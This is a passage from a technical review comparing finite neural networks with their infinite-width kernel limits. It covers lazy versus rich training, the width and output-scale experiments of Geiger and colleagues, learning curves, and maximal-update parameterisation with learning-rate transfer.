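| Both with data augmentation (and the kernel with whitening, the network with all settings in the second row) | +7.8 | +15.1 | +2.9 |

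Preprocessing alone can change whether the pooled network or its kernel scores higher. Whitening is a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixels, and the team used a version with an adjustable constant that keeps the whitening partial. It raised the pooled kernel from 77.0% to 83.2% and the pooled network from 80.6% to 83.8%. A paper that whitened the images only for the kernel would therefore show the kernel ahead by 2.6 points, while one that whitened them only for the network would show the network ahead by 6.8.

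Weight decay and early stopping raised the flattened network's accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9% with the learning rate still small. Allowing a large learning rate as well added only 1.6 points. The base comparison was also unequal, because the team tuned a ridge term for the kernel, which acts much like early stopping, while the network had neither weight decay nor early stopping.

The effect of a large learning rate depended on both the architecture and the parameterisation. For the fully connected and pooled networks, it added about 2 points in the NTK parameterisation and about 1 point in the standard one. For the flattened network, it did little in the NTK parameterisation but added 5 points in the standard one.

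### Randomness in the initial weights

Most of the fully connected network's 12-point deficit comes from random initialisation rather than feature learning. Some of the randomness in a finite network's starting weights survives training and adds to its test error. The exact kernel predictor has no such randomness, because it equals the average prediction over infinitely many random initialisations.

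Linearised networks let us separate the two effects because they cannot learn features at any width. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, a single linearised fully connected network reached about 49%, also far below the kernel's 58.3%. Averaging an ensemble of such networks gave 58.0%, and averaging 64 ordinary networks gave 58.1%. For this architecture, ordinary training, linearised training and the exact kernel therefore reach nearly the same accuracy once averaging removes the randomness.

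Centring removes the randomness that comes from the initial output. It raised the fully connected network from 46.2% to 51.7% but made little difference to the pooled one. Averaging, however, widened the pooled network's lead over the kernel to 8.2 points. Comparing a single network with an exact kernel therefore understates the benefit of feature learning in this case, because the kernel is already an average over random initialisations.

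### Settings that have no counterpart on the kernel side

A fair comparison can use the same whitening for the network and the kernel and, with enough computing power, the same data augmentation. It can't equalise the learning rate, because an exact kernel has none. A rate high enough to break the match between a wide network and its kernel may also help precisely because it changes the features.

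Weight decay raises the same problem. It pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge term on the kernel corresponds to pulling them towards their initial values. When the team applied that second penalty to finite networks, it brought no benefit. Ordinary weight decay therefore changes what the network converges to in a way that no ridge term can reproduce. One could treat the 15-point effect of weight decay and early stopping on the flattened network as a confound or as part of the benefit of leaving the lazy regime. I don't think the design can settle this, since it changes regularisation and feature learning at once.

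*Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2020) gives the usual argument for attributing the network's lead to feature learning. The architecture alone determines an infinite network's kernel, so the kernel cannot adapt to the data. In a toy model with two linear layers and 20 data points, Aitchison showed that a narrow network's kernel can vary, but that this variation disappears as the width grows. When the data did not match the model's assumptions, test performance peaked at a moderate width and then declined. The argument fits the pooled networks well but not the fully connected ones, where a fixed kernel does as well as an average of 64 trained networks.

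### How error falls with more data

All the comparisons so far use a single training set size, and which method does better can depend on that size. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared exact convolutional kernels with a ResNet-34 on tiny subsets of CIFAR-10. With 320 images, a 14-layer kernel reached 36.6% accuracy and the ResNet 33.2%. With 640 images the kernel led by only 1 percentage point, and with 1,280 the ResNet could do better.

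Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compared learning curves. Test error often falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples, so a larger β means that error falls faster as data is added. Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They compared a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, the tangent kernel of that finite network at initialisation, and the exact infinite-width kernel.

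They trained all three with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and stopped each at its lowest test error, which treats the two sides more equally than the earlier studies did. Solving the kernel equations directly with a tuned ridge term gave worse results, so the shared training setup did not handicap the kernels.

The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the finite-width kernel. If these power laws hold, the network needs about 10 times as much data to halve its error, and the infinite-width kernel needs about 26 times as much to halve its own. On a second task, deciding whether a photographed house number digit is odd or even, the exponents were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19, in the same order.

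Vyas and colleagues then varied the network's training on the dogs-and-horses task.

| Network's training | Exponent β |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.307 |
| Width 16 | 0.276 |
| Width 1,024 | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All examples in every step | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping | 0.292 |

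The infinite-width kernel's exponent stayed between 0.213 and 0.219, so the network scaled better than that kernel under every change except the 1,000-fold cut in the learning rate, where it scaled slightly worse. With 4,000 examples, the network's error at low learning rates was also higher than the infinite-width kernel's, though still lower than the finite-width kernel's.

This result does not show that large learning rates account for the whole advantage. Vyas and colleagues could not tell whether their lowest rates had reached the limit of infinitely small steps. On a simpler artificial task they did reach it, and the network still had a lower error than both kernels, although larger rates helped further.

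In a further experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained the network on n examples, computed its tangent kernel at the final weights and fitted a kernel predictor with it on n examples. The predictor's error was close to the network's at every n, so the change in the kernel is enough to account for the network's better performance. The kernel also has to keep changing as the training set grows. When they froze the kernel learned from 16,000 or 64,000 examples and used it for other training set sizes, the exponent was only about 0.1. These results are stronger evidence for feature learning than the difference between a network and an infinite-width kernel, because the starting and final kernels come from the same network.

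### Later records for fixed kernels

Fixed kernels improved quickly on CIFAR-10 after 2019. Lee and colleagues reached 84.8% in 2020 with whitening and data augmentation. A single kernel for all the augmented images would have required too much computation, so they averaged 32 predictors, each fitted to a differently augmented copy of the training set. Their best kernel corresponds to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, and it usually did better than the tangent kernel. The tangent kernel is the right baseline for lazy training, but other fixed kernels can be more accurate.

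Also in 2020, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues reached 89.8% with a kernel based on a convolutional architecture called Myrtle. According to *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, that kernel does not correspond to any finite network, and its designers tuned it on the test set.

In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised the record for a fixed kernel on CIFAR-10 to 91.2%. They used altered copies to expand the training set 20-fold, to a million images, and spread the calculation over many machines. A finite Myrtle network with augmentation had reached 96.0%, which is 4.8 points higher. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes, the network led by 10.4 points. Adlam and colleagues note that it is unknown how much of the remaining gap comes from data augmentation, which networks can use with far less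 computation.

Some of their other results suggest that it could be a large part. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, their kernel reached 44.7% accuracy with no more augmentation than the comparison networks used. A ResNet-18 had reached 43.1%, and a newer convolutional design 45.4%.

On CIFAR-5m, a Myrtle kernel with 1.6 million training images reached 89.5%, and a ResNet-18 trained on the same dataset reached 89.4%. The comparison is not matched, because the architectures differ and separate groups trained the two models. Still, the similar accuracies fit poorly with the learning curves of Vyas and colleagues, which imply that the network's lead should grow with the amount of data.

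The CIFAR-10 scores above 91.2% come from kernels that are adjusted during training. In *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2024) trained a model that stores a table of similarities for each layer instead of features or weights in the usual sense. Training adjusts these tables, but a penalty discourages them from moving away from the values that a fixed infinite-width kernel would have, so a very large penalty would bring back the fixed kernel. An earlier version of the model reached 92.7%, and the 2024 version reached 94.5%, close to the roughly 95% of standard ResNets.

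This is some evidence that fixed kernels do worse because they are not learned, since the model is otherwise still a kernel method. But the comparison with 91.2% is not controlled either, because the learned kernels used a different, ResNet-like architecture and an approximation that replaces the training set with a smaller set of learned reference points. Milsom and colleagues got from 92.7% to 94.5% mainly by adding random noise to the similarity tables and training for longer. That 1.8-point gain is larger than the 1.5 points by which the earlier learned kernel beat the best fixed one.

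## Varying width and output scale on a grid: Geiger and colleagues

Most comparisons between exact kernels and finite networks don't establish how lazy the finite network was. The fully connected network in the comparison by Jaehoon Lee and colleagues had a width N of 2,048 units per layer and an output scale α of 1, which gives a richness γ = 1/(α√N) of about 0.02. A network that lazy should behave much like its kernel, and an average of 64 such networks did. Measuring how richness affects test error requires varying it deliberately. Geiger and colleagues did this by training the same architecture at many widths and output scales, in work that appeared at the same time as that of Chizat and colleagues.

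### The design

The basic network had three hidden layers of equal width, no biases, and a smoothed version of the ReLU as its activation. Geiger and colleagues centred its output and multiplied it by α. They varied both α, over 11 orders of magnitude, and the width N, and trained 10 to 20 networks from different random weights at each combination. Most runs used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The team split the classes at random into two groups and trained the networks to tell the groups apart, with 10,000 images for training and 50,000 for testing.

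Training ended when the network had classified every training image correctly by a set margin, so nobody had to choose a number of epochs. The loss was a smoothed hinge loss, in which an image stops contributing once it passes that margin. All the networks therefore fitted their training data, unlike the linearised VGG-11 of Chizat and colleagues. This stopping rule works only if the network is large enough to fit every image. *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020) describes a sharp line in the plane of width and output scale that separates such networks from those that are too small.

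The team also didn't have to choose a learning rate. They divided the loss by α² and approximated gradient flow by adjusting the step size during training, so that no step changed any training output by more than 0.1 and the gradient stayed nearly the same from one step to the next. An adaptive step shrinks when the sharpness grows, so it avoids the divergence that dividing by α² alone causes on the rich side. Making the limit on the gradient's change 100 times stricter roughly doubled the computing time and changed the outputs by less than a thousandth.

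### Why the results line up against α√N

At each width, the test error changes as α rises, and in wider networks the change comes at a smaller α. When Geiger and colleagues plotted the error against α√N instead, the curves for all widths coincided after they shifted and stretched each one to the same range. They needed this adjustment because wider networks have lower error overall. The collapse therefore locates the boundary between the regimes, but it doesn't mean that richness alone determines the error. The curves for the kernel change coincided without adjustment when plotted against α√N, and the change reached the size of the initial kernel at the boundary. At the lazy end, with α√N of 1,000 or more, the networks had reached their kernel solution, with the same test error as a predictor that used the frozen initial kernel.

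The collapse occurs because α√N determines whether the hidden units change before training ends. A lazy network fits its data in a time of order 1, but its hidden units move at a speed of about 1/(α√N), so they need a time of about α√N to change noticeably. If α√N is much larger than 1, training ends before they have changed, and if it is much smaller than 1, they change while the output is still far from its target. The boundary is at α of order 1/√N, which is about 0.1 for a width of 100 and 0.01 for a width of 10,000.

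A similar argument gives the size of the kernel change on the rich side. By the time the hidden units have changed, the output has only reached about α√N, so the weights still have to grow. Suppose they all grow by a common factor. In a network with L weight matrices, the output grows as that factor to the power L, so the factor must be about γ^(1/L). The gradient with respect to one matrix involves the other L − 1, and the kernel multiplies two gradients, so the kernel change is about

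γ^(2(L−1)/L).

For the two-weight model, L is 2 and the formula gives an exponent of 1, which is exact. For networks with three weight matrices it gives 1.33, and Geiger and colleagues measured 1.25. For six matrices it gives 1.67, and they measured 1.7. They offer the argument as a heuristic, and it assumes an activation that grows linearly for large inputs.

With ordinary ReLUs, there is a band between the rich and lazy regimes in which the kernel change falls only as 1/√α, so raising α 100-fold reduces it by a factor of 10. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the gradient, which occur each time a ReLU switches on or off for some image. The number of switches is proportional to 1/α, and if the jumps are unrelated, their sum grows only as the square root of their number. ReLU networks may therefore need a larger α to become lazy than the theory for smooth activations implies.

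Pellegrini and Biroli (2020), in *An analytic theory of shallow networks dynamics for hinge loss classification*, find the same boundary for networks with one hidden layer. They add that the amount of data matters. A network with a large α starts on the lazy path and would eventually leave it, but with a finite training set it fits every training example and stops before that happens.

Widening a network at a fixed α makes it lazier. This explained an odd result from the same group's earlier work, in which the test error of the average of several networks was lowest at a moderate width and rose beyond it. Widening had moved the networks out of the rich regime, which must have been the better one in that case. Maximal-update parameterisation avoids this shift by shrinking the output scale as the network widens.

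### Which regime did better

Geiger and colleagues then repeated the sweep over α for other datasets, architectures and optimisers, always with 10,000 training images in two groups.

| Network | Data | Training | Lower test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected | EMNIST (handwritten letters) | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | Gradient flow | Lazy |
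| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Adam | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST, 10 principal components | Gradient flow | About equal, rich slightly better |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Adam | Rich |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Adam | Unclear |

The two CIFAR-10 rows with Adam suggest that the architecture caused the difference, since both used the same optimiser and images. The convolutional results are weaker evidence than the gradient-flow results, though, because Adam requires choosing a learning rate and largely undoes the division by α², and the batches of 32 images add noise.

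The convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST did best in a narrow range of intermediate α. Comparing one very lazy network with one very rich one would have missed this range. In the main Fashion-MNIST experiment, test error also rose sharply for very rich networks, once α√N fell below 0.0001, so "rich" in the table doesn't mean as rich as possible.

The row with 10 principal components shows that the data matter too. The team kept only the ten directions in which the digit images vary most. This made the task harder, and lazy training lost the advantage it had with the same kind of network on full MNIST images.

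The random grouping of classes is a weakness of the whole table. A rule that puts, say, sandals and coats in one group and bags and shirts in the other is unlike most rules people want a classifier to learn. Geiger and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with more meaningful groups.

### Noise from the initial weights

Geiger and colleagues found that in both regimes the variance of the output across initialisations falls as 1/N, where N is the width. The average of 20 networks had nearly the same test error at every width. Widening a network therefore helps here only by reducing this variance, which averaging several narrower networks also does. Going from three to nine hidden layers made single networks worse but hardly affected their average, so the extra layers probably just added variance.

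This noise can hide which regime does better. On Fashion-MNIST, the lazy networks outperformed the rich ones once the team averaged them. The convolutional network on CIFAR-10 performed better in the rich regime with or without averaging, so noise does not explain its result.

The noise can differ between lazy and rich networks. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, measured it on a task that strongly favours feature learning, where the inputs were points on a sphere in ten dimensions and the target was a polynomial in a single direction. For every combination of settings, they trained 400 networks, from 20 random training sets and 20 random initialisations, with a learning rate small enough to stay close to gradient flow. At any given number of examples, richer networks had less variance. Comparing single networks at the same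 width therefore makes the lazy regime look worse than it would at infinite width, and comparing averages removes this effect.

They also asked how many examples it takes before finite width starts to hurt. The error of the infinite-width tangent kernel on this task falls as 1/P², where P is the number of examples. The error from random initialisation stays at about 1/N however much data there is. The two are equal when

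1/P² = 1/N, or P = √N.

For a width of 1,000 that is only about 32 examples, leaving constants aside. Beyond this point more data helps the infinite kernel much more than the finite network. Lazy networks of finite width were always worse than the infinite kernel. Rich networks did better than the kernel for a middle range of P, then fell behind it at larger P. The sign of the feature-learning gap can thus depend on the number of examples, even with the same network, task and learning rate rule.

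The crossover should come much later on realistic tasks. If the error of the infinite network falls as P^(−β), the same calculation gives P = N^(1/β). With β = 0.5 and a width of 1,000, that is a million examples. This is an extrapolation, but the team found the same general pattern with wide ResNets trained to tell animals from vehicles on CIFAR-10. The rich networks beat the lazy ones, and the lazy ones gained more from averaging.

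### Kernels taken from trained networks

Two years before Vyas and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues fitted a kernel predictor with the final tangent kernel of a wide ResNet trained on a two-group version of CIFAR-10. This predictor performed as well as the network, while a predictor with the initial kernel did worse.

The final kernel already contains information about the training labels, so fitting the same labels again may be a weak test. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, avoided this by fitting the frozen kernel on a separate training set of the same size. They trained a network with 16 convolutional layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits. The final kernel again performed as well as the network, and slightly better at the largest training size. That small advantage may come from the extra data, since the procedure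 uses one set of images to shape the kernel and another to fit the predictor. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues found the same agreement on their polynomial task at every width and output scale they tried.

To see how the kernel had improved, Paccolat and colleagues looked at the ten eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the largest eigenvalues. Before training, none was closely related to the odd-or-even label, but after training the first one accounted for most of the overlap with the label.

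### When feature learning speeds up learning

All of Geiger and colleagues' results in the table use one training set size. Paccolat and colleagues varied the size, n, and measured the learning-curve exponent β. For the convolutional network on odd and even digits, β was about 0.5 for the rich network and about 0.3 for the initial kernel, which Geiger and colleagues round to 1/2 and 1/3. With the rounded exponents, halving the error takes 4 times as much data for the rich network and 8 times for the kernel. The rich network was also better at every size tested.

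To explain the difference, Paccolat and colleagues used a task simple enough to analyse. The inputs are random points in d dimensions, and the label depends only on the first coordinate, so the two classes form parallel stripes. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units. Their predictions for the exponents were

β_lazy = d/(3d − 2) and β_rich = (2d − 1)/(3d − 2),

and their experiments in 5 and 10 dimensions agreed with both. In 10 dimensions the exponents are 0.36 and 0.68. Halving the error then takes about 7 times as much data in the lazy regime and 2.8 times as much in the rich one.

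The mechanism is a kind of compression of the uninformative input directions. The initial kernel treats all directions alike, as in the teacher experiment of Chizat and colleagues. In the rich regime, the n training examples together push each hidden unit's weights along the informative direction. Their pushes along the other directions are random and mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of relative size 1/√n. The weights along the informative direction therefore end up about √n times larger than those along the others, or roughly 30 times larger with 1,000 examples. This has the same effect on the network as shrinking all the uninformative coordinates by that factor.

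Paccolat and colleagues checked this by shrinking the useless coordinates by hand and using the frozen initial kernel on the modified data. Its test error came close to that of the rich network. This is a good test because it recovers most of the benefit of feature learning with a single change to the data and no feature learning. The advantage is smaller if more directions matter. When the label depends on two coordinates out of three, the predicted exponents are 3/7 and 1/2.

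### Why fully connected networks lose on images

The stripe model makes it more puzzling that fully connected networks do better on images when trained lazily, since images surely have many useless directions too, such as pixels in the corners. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, first confirmed that lazy training does better for infinitely wide fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, over a range of training set sizes. They solved the exact kernel problem for lazy training and averaged networks with 1,000 units per layer for rich training, so initialisation noise cannot account for the result.

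Their explanation is that rich training produces sparse solutions. However wide the network is, its hidden units gather into a limited number of distinct directions, at most about as many as there are training examples. A ReLU network with few directions has a kink along each of them. This is fine if the target depends on a few directions, as in the stripe model. But if the target varies smoothly in every direction, representing it well takes a continuous spread of units, which the lazy network keeps from its random initialisation.

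The extreme case is a target that is the same everywhere. Petrini and colleagues trained both kinds of network to output the constant 1 on a sphere in d dimensions. For this and any other sufficiently smooth target, their theory gives

β_lazy = 2 + 2/(d − 1) and β_rich = 1 + 3/(d − 1),

where β now describes the mean squared error. The two agree on a circle (d = 2), but in five dimensions they are 2.5 and 1.75, so the lazy network improves faster with more data. If the target is rough, the exponents are equal. The derivation relies on scaling arguments and on a network with a single hidden layer, and the rich formula describes the solution with the smallest weights. Petrini and colleagues found that gradient descent takes impractically long to reach this solution exactly, although their experiments with a little regularisation matched the formula.

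For images, they suggested that the relevant smooth directions are small deformations. A shoe still looks like a shoe when parts of the picture move by a pixel or so, so the prediction should hardly change. They measured how much each predictor changed under such deformations, divided by how much it changed under random noise of the same size. This ratio was lower for the lazy networks on all three datasets. The rich networks did learn to ignore pixels at the edge of the image, which is the benefit expected from the stripe model, but the loss of smoothness seems to have outweighed it.

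The evidence for this last step is only a correlation, since the lazy networks were both smoother and more accurate. Nobody smoothed a rich network to see whether it would catch up in accuracy, the way Paccolat and colleagues compressed the data for a lazy one. The explanation also doesn't cover convolutional networks. Petrini and colleagues point out that the best architectures are often sensitive to deformations at first and become more stable as they learn features, so filters and pooling often don't provide the smoothness from the start. It is an open question why sparse features help convolutional networks and hurt fully connected ones.

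### Putting the noise back

Gradient flow made Geiger and colleagues' comparison fair, but it also excluded any effect that larger or noisier steps might have. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) later varied α together with the noise of stochastic gradient descent, measured as the learning rate divided by the batch size. They trained on 1,024 images until the hinge loss reached exactly zero, so the stopping rule again determined the number of steps.

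The lowest test error was now in the rich regime, even for a fully connected network classifying MNIST digits as odd or even. The lazy advantage in the 2020 table therefore does not hold for every way of training a fully connected network. The later experiment also used fewer images, different labels and a deeper network, so noise may not be the only reason the result reversed.

In the rich regime, both the best noise level and the highest stable noise level shrank as the network became richer. For the fully connected network, both shrank roughly as α^(2/3), so reducing α 1,000-fold lowered them about 100-fold. As in the two-weight model, no single learning rate suits every output scale.

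Noise can also take a network out of the lazy regime. Sclocchi and colleagues set α so high that γ, in the notation used here, was about 0.00003. Such networks stay lazy when trained with small steps. With enough noise, the total movement of the weights became as large as the initial weights, and around that point the test error began to fall. The noise needed to reach that point fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of training images, so a setting that is lazy with 1,000 images may not be lazy with 50,000.

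On CIFAR-10 with 1,024 images, adding noise to a lazy convolutional network increased its test error, while lowering α to make the network richer reduced it. The ranking may change again when the training set isn't fixed. When Atanasov and colleagues trained on fresh data at every step in their 2024 sweep, very rich networks often performed best.

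## Two ways to make a network infinitely wide: Yang and Hu

Geiger and colleagues found that widening a network at a fixed output scale makes it lazier. In the limit that Jacot and colleagues studied, an infinitely wide network is a kernel method. Many researchers believed that width alone stops a network from learning features. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* attributes this belief to the dominance of tangent kernel theory. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that whether an infinitely wide network learns features depends on its parameterisation, which is the rule for how the initial weights and learning rates scale with the width N. Under some rules the features stop changing as N grows, while under others they keep changing at any width.

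### One gradient step

Take a network with N hidden units and a single input number x:

f(x) = v₁φ(u₁x) + … + v_Nφ(u_Nx)

Here φ is the activation function, the uᵢ are the hidden weights and the vᵢ are the output weights. Suppose x and the uᵢ are of order 1. Let ηᵤ and ηᵥ be the learning rates of the two layers, and let ℓ′ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. One step of gradient descent on one example changes the weights by

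Δuᵢ = −ηᵤ ℓ′ vᵢ φ′(uᵢx) x and Δvᵢ = −ηᵥ ℓ′ φ(uᵢx).

Each hidden unit's activation therefore moves by about ηᵤ times the size of its output weight, v. Changes in the output weights move the output by about Nηᵥ, and changes in the hidden weights move it by about Nηᵤv². Both effects are sums over N units whose contributions have the same sign, so nothing cancels. Training is stable at large width only if neither sum grows with N.

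The standard parameterisation, the default in common software, uses a single learning rate and gives each weight an initial size of about one over the square root of the number of inputs to its layer. In a network of width N, the output weights therefore start at about 1/√N. Each training step changes the output by N times the learning rate, so the learning rate has to shrink as 1/N.

The NTK parameterisation puts a factor of 1/√N in front of the sum. A factor m in front of a layer has the same effect as multiplying its initial weights by m and its learning rate by m². The output weights therefore again start at a scale of 1/√N, but theirs is the only learning rate that shrinks as 1/N.

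Maximal-update parameterisation (muP) initialises the output weights at a scale of 1/N. This lets the hidden weights have a learning rate N times larger than in the NTK parameterisation without changing the output too much.

| | Standard | NTK | muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial hidden weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Initial output weights | 1/√N | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | η/N | η | ηN |
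| Learning rate, output weights | η/N | η/N | η/N |
| Movement of a hidden activation in one step | 1/N^1.5 | 1/√N | 1 |
| The same at N = 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same at N = 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 |

The entries omit constants, and η does not depend on N. In all three cases the output moves by an amount of order 1, so all three networks learn. In an NTK network with 10,000 units, each unit moves by only 0.01 and has an output weight of about 0.01, but the 10,000 contributions add up to 1, so the predictions can change without any unit changing noticeably. In muP the output weights are only 0.0001, so the units have to move by about 1 to have the same effect.

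The NTK parameterisation keeps the output scale α at 1, while muP sets it to 1/√N, the scale at which Geiger and colleagues found the boundary between the lazy and rich regimes.

### Deeper networks

With two or more hidden layers, features in the standard parameterisation freeze more slowly as width grows than they do with one. Yang and Hu illustrate this with a linear network that has two hidden layers, training only the N × N matrix between them. If the learning rate is N^(−c), the first step changes the output by about N^(1−c), so the output stays bounded only if c is at least 1. At c = 1, the activations in the second hidden layer move by about 1/√N, as in the NTK parameterisation.

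muP changes the standard parameterisation by dividing the output by √N and using a learning rate that does not depend on N. These changes let the middle layers learn features, but the first layer's activations would still move by only 1/N, so muP also multiplies that layer's learning rate by N. Yang and Hu tested the stability prediction on CIFAR-10 with ReLU networks and squared loss. The largest usable learning rate fell as 1/N in the standard parameterisation and stayed constant in muP.

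They also proved a result about all rules that scale initial weights and learning rates by powers of N. If a rule keeps the activations and outputs bounded and lets the output change during training, its infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. A rule under which activations move by N^(−1/4) per step still has a kernel limit, though the network approaches it more slowly as N grows. Any rule that learns features must also have an initial output that shrinks to zero as N grows. The proof covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained for a fixed number of steps as N grows.

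### Larger learning rates with cross-entropy loss

The claim that the standard parameterisation freezes features assumes that the outputs must stay bounded. They must for squared loss, where a larger output produces a larger error signal and therefore a larger step. With cross-entropy loss, the error signal is the difference between a predicted probability and the label, so it can't exceed 1 in size however large the outputs become.

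*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks with at least two hidden layers. With cross-entropy loss, if the learning rate falls only as 1/√N with width N, the outputs grow as √N, but the hidden activations and gradients stay bounded and the hidden-layer features keep changing at any width. If the learning rate falls more slowly, training diverges.

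In practice, the best learning rates for fully connected networks on MNIST and for GPT language models fell much more slowly than 1/N as the width N grew, often at about 1/√N. When the width grows from 256 to 4,096, a 1/N rule cuts the learning rate 16-fold and a 1/√N rule cuts it 4-fold. An ordinary wide classifier with a tuned learning rate may therefore be much richer than the older theory implies.

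### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu tested the two limits on tasks that depend on learned features. The first was Word2Vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word from raw text. A network with one hidden layer learns to predict a missing word from the words around it. After training, the hidden activations for each word serve as its vector. The vectors are then tested on analogies. For example, the vector for "man" minus "woman" plus "queen" should lie closest to "king".

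For most nonlinear networks, the computation needed to find the exact muP limit grows exponentially with the number of training steps, so Yang and Hu used the identity as the activation function. With this activation, an infinitely wide muP network is equivalent to a finite one that has a particular non-random initialisation and as many hidden units as inputs and outputs combined, about 143,000 here.

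| Accuracy on analogies (%) | text8 (100 million characters of Wikipedia) | fil9 (a larger extract) |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 41.58 | 54.24 |
| Width 1,024 | 42.56 | 55.69 |
| muP limit | 43.31 | 56.45 |
| Kernel limit | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros are expected because training in the kernel limit leaves the word vectors at their random initial values, so the answer to each analogy is a random word out of about 71,000. For the same reason, pretraining a network on one task doesn't help when only a new last layer is trained for another task. Yang and Hu proved that such pretraining is useless in the kernel limit even if the second stage retrains the whole network.

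This experiment scores the features directly, so a method with fixed random features was bound to fail. It is strong evidence that the kernel limit is a poor model of pretraining, but it does not measure how much worse a kernel would do in ordinary classification, where only the predictions are scored.

The second task is more favourable to the kernel limit because the last layer carries over this time, and the kernel limit can still learn a useful starting point for that layer. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A model sees one example each of five characters and must then classify new examples of them, so guessing gives 20%. Yang and Hu pretrained each model on many such problems, using a method that looks for initial weights that let the model learn a new problem in a few gradient steps. They tuned the initial weight scale and the pretraining learning rate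 separately for each model.

The kernel limit reached 41.7%. A muP network with eight hidden units reached 64.5%, and wider ones approached the muP limit from below. The linear muP limit also beat the kernel limits of a ReLU network, so on this task learned features helped more than nonlinearity did. The separate tuning makes this a fairer measurement than the word analogies, but the task was still chosen because it depends on features.

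### Do networks of practical width match the limit?

A limit is useful for measurement only if real networks come close to it. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained muP networks of many widths and used the widest to approximate the infinite-width limit. They compared losses, predictions on individual test examples and internal features, mostly in online training, where each step uses fresh data.

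| Task | Width that nearly matches the limit | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, ResNet | 128 | One pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 512 | Four passes, with heavy augmentation |
| Wikitext-103, transformer | About 4,000 | One pass |

These widths are within the range that practitioners use; GPT-3 had a width of up to 12,288. Predictions on individual images agreed across widths, as did the average loss and, on CIFAR-5m, the sharpness. This agreement did not appear in the NTK parameterisation. In a smaller test with fully connected networks, the loss curves agreed across widths in muP but not in the standard parameterisation.

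On the harder tasks, networks of different widths agreed early on and then diverged, the narrowest first. A single wide network beat an average of many narrow ones, whereas in Geiger and colleagues' experiments the average of 20 networks had nearly the same error at every width. Randomness in the initialisation therefore explains only part of the difference between narrow and wide networks. In a lazy example that the team could analyse, the eigenvalues of the averaged tangent kernel hardly depended on width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and these components take longer to learn.

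Offline training, which reuses a fixed set of examples, also weakened the agreement. On 200,000 images, the test losses converged to a common value as width grew, but the training losses did not. On 50,000 images with half the labels noisy, some averages of narrower networks outperformed averages of wider ones. Most of the kernel comparisons so far used small fixed training sets, so the good agreement in the table may not carry over to them.

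### Learning rates that transfer across widths

If muP networks of different widths train in nearly the same way, the best learning rate for a narrow network should also suit a wide one. Language model developers use this to tune on small models, since a search at full size would take too much compute. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the learning rate transfers across widths in deep linear networks, and several groups have measured this transfer in language models.

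*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) tests small models at widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. The best learning rate at width 128 was nearly optimal at the other widths, with loss differing by at most 0.8%. In *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025), which covers models that send each word to a few specialised subnetworks, the best learning rate rose slightly with width. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that learning-rate transfer works mainly early in training, and that weight decay must be adjusted for it to last longer.

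Successful hyperparameter transfer is weak evidence that features change in the way the theory describes. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, trained GPT models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In this setting muP differs from the standard parameterisation in four ways, and they tried all 16 combinations. Almost all of muP's advantage came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which stores a vector for each word. The standard parameterisation with only this change transferred about as well as muP, and muP without it became unstable in the same way as the standard parameterisation.

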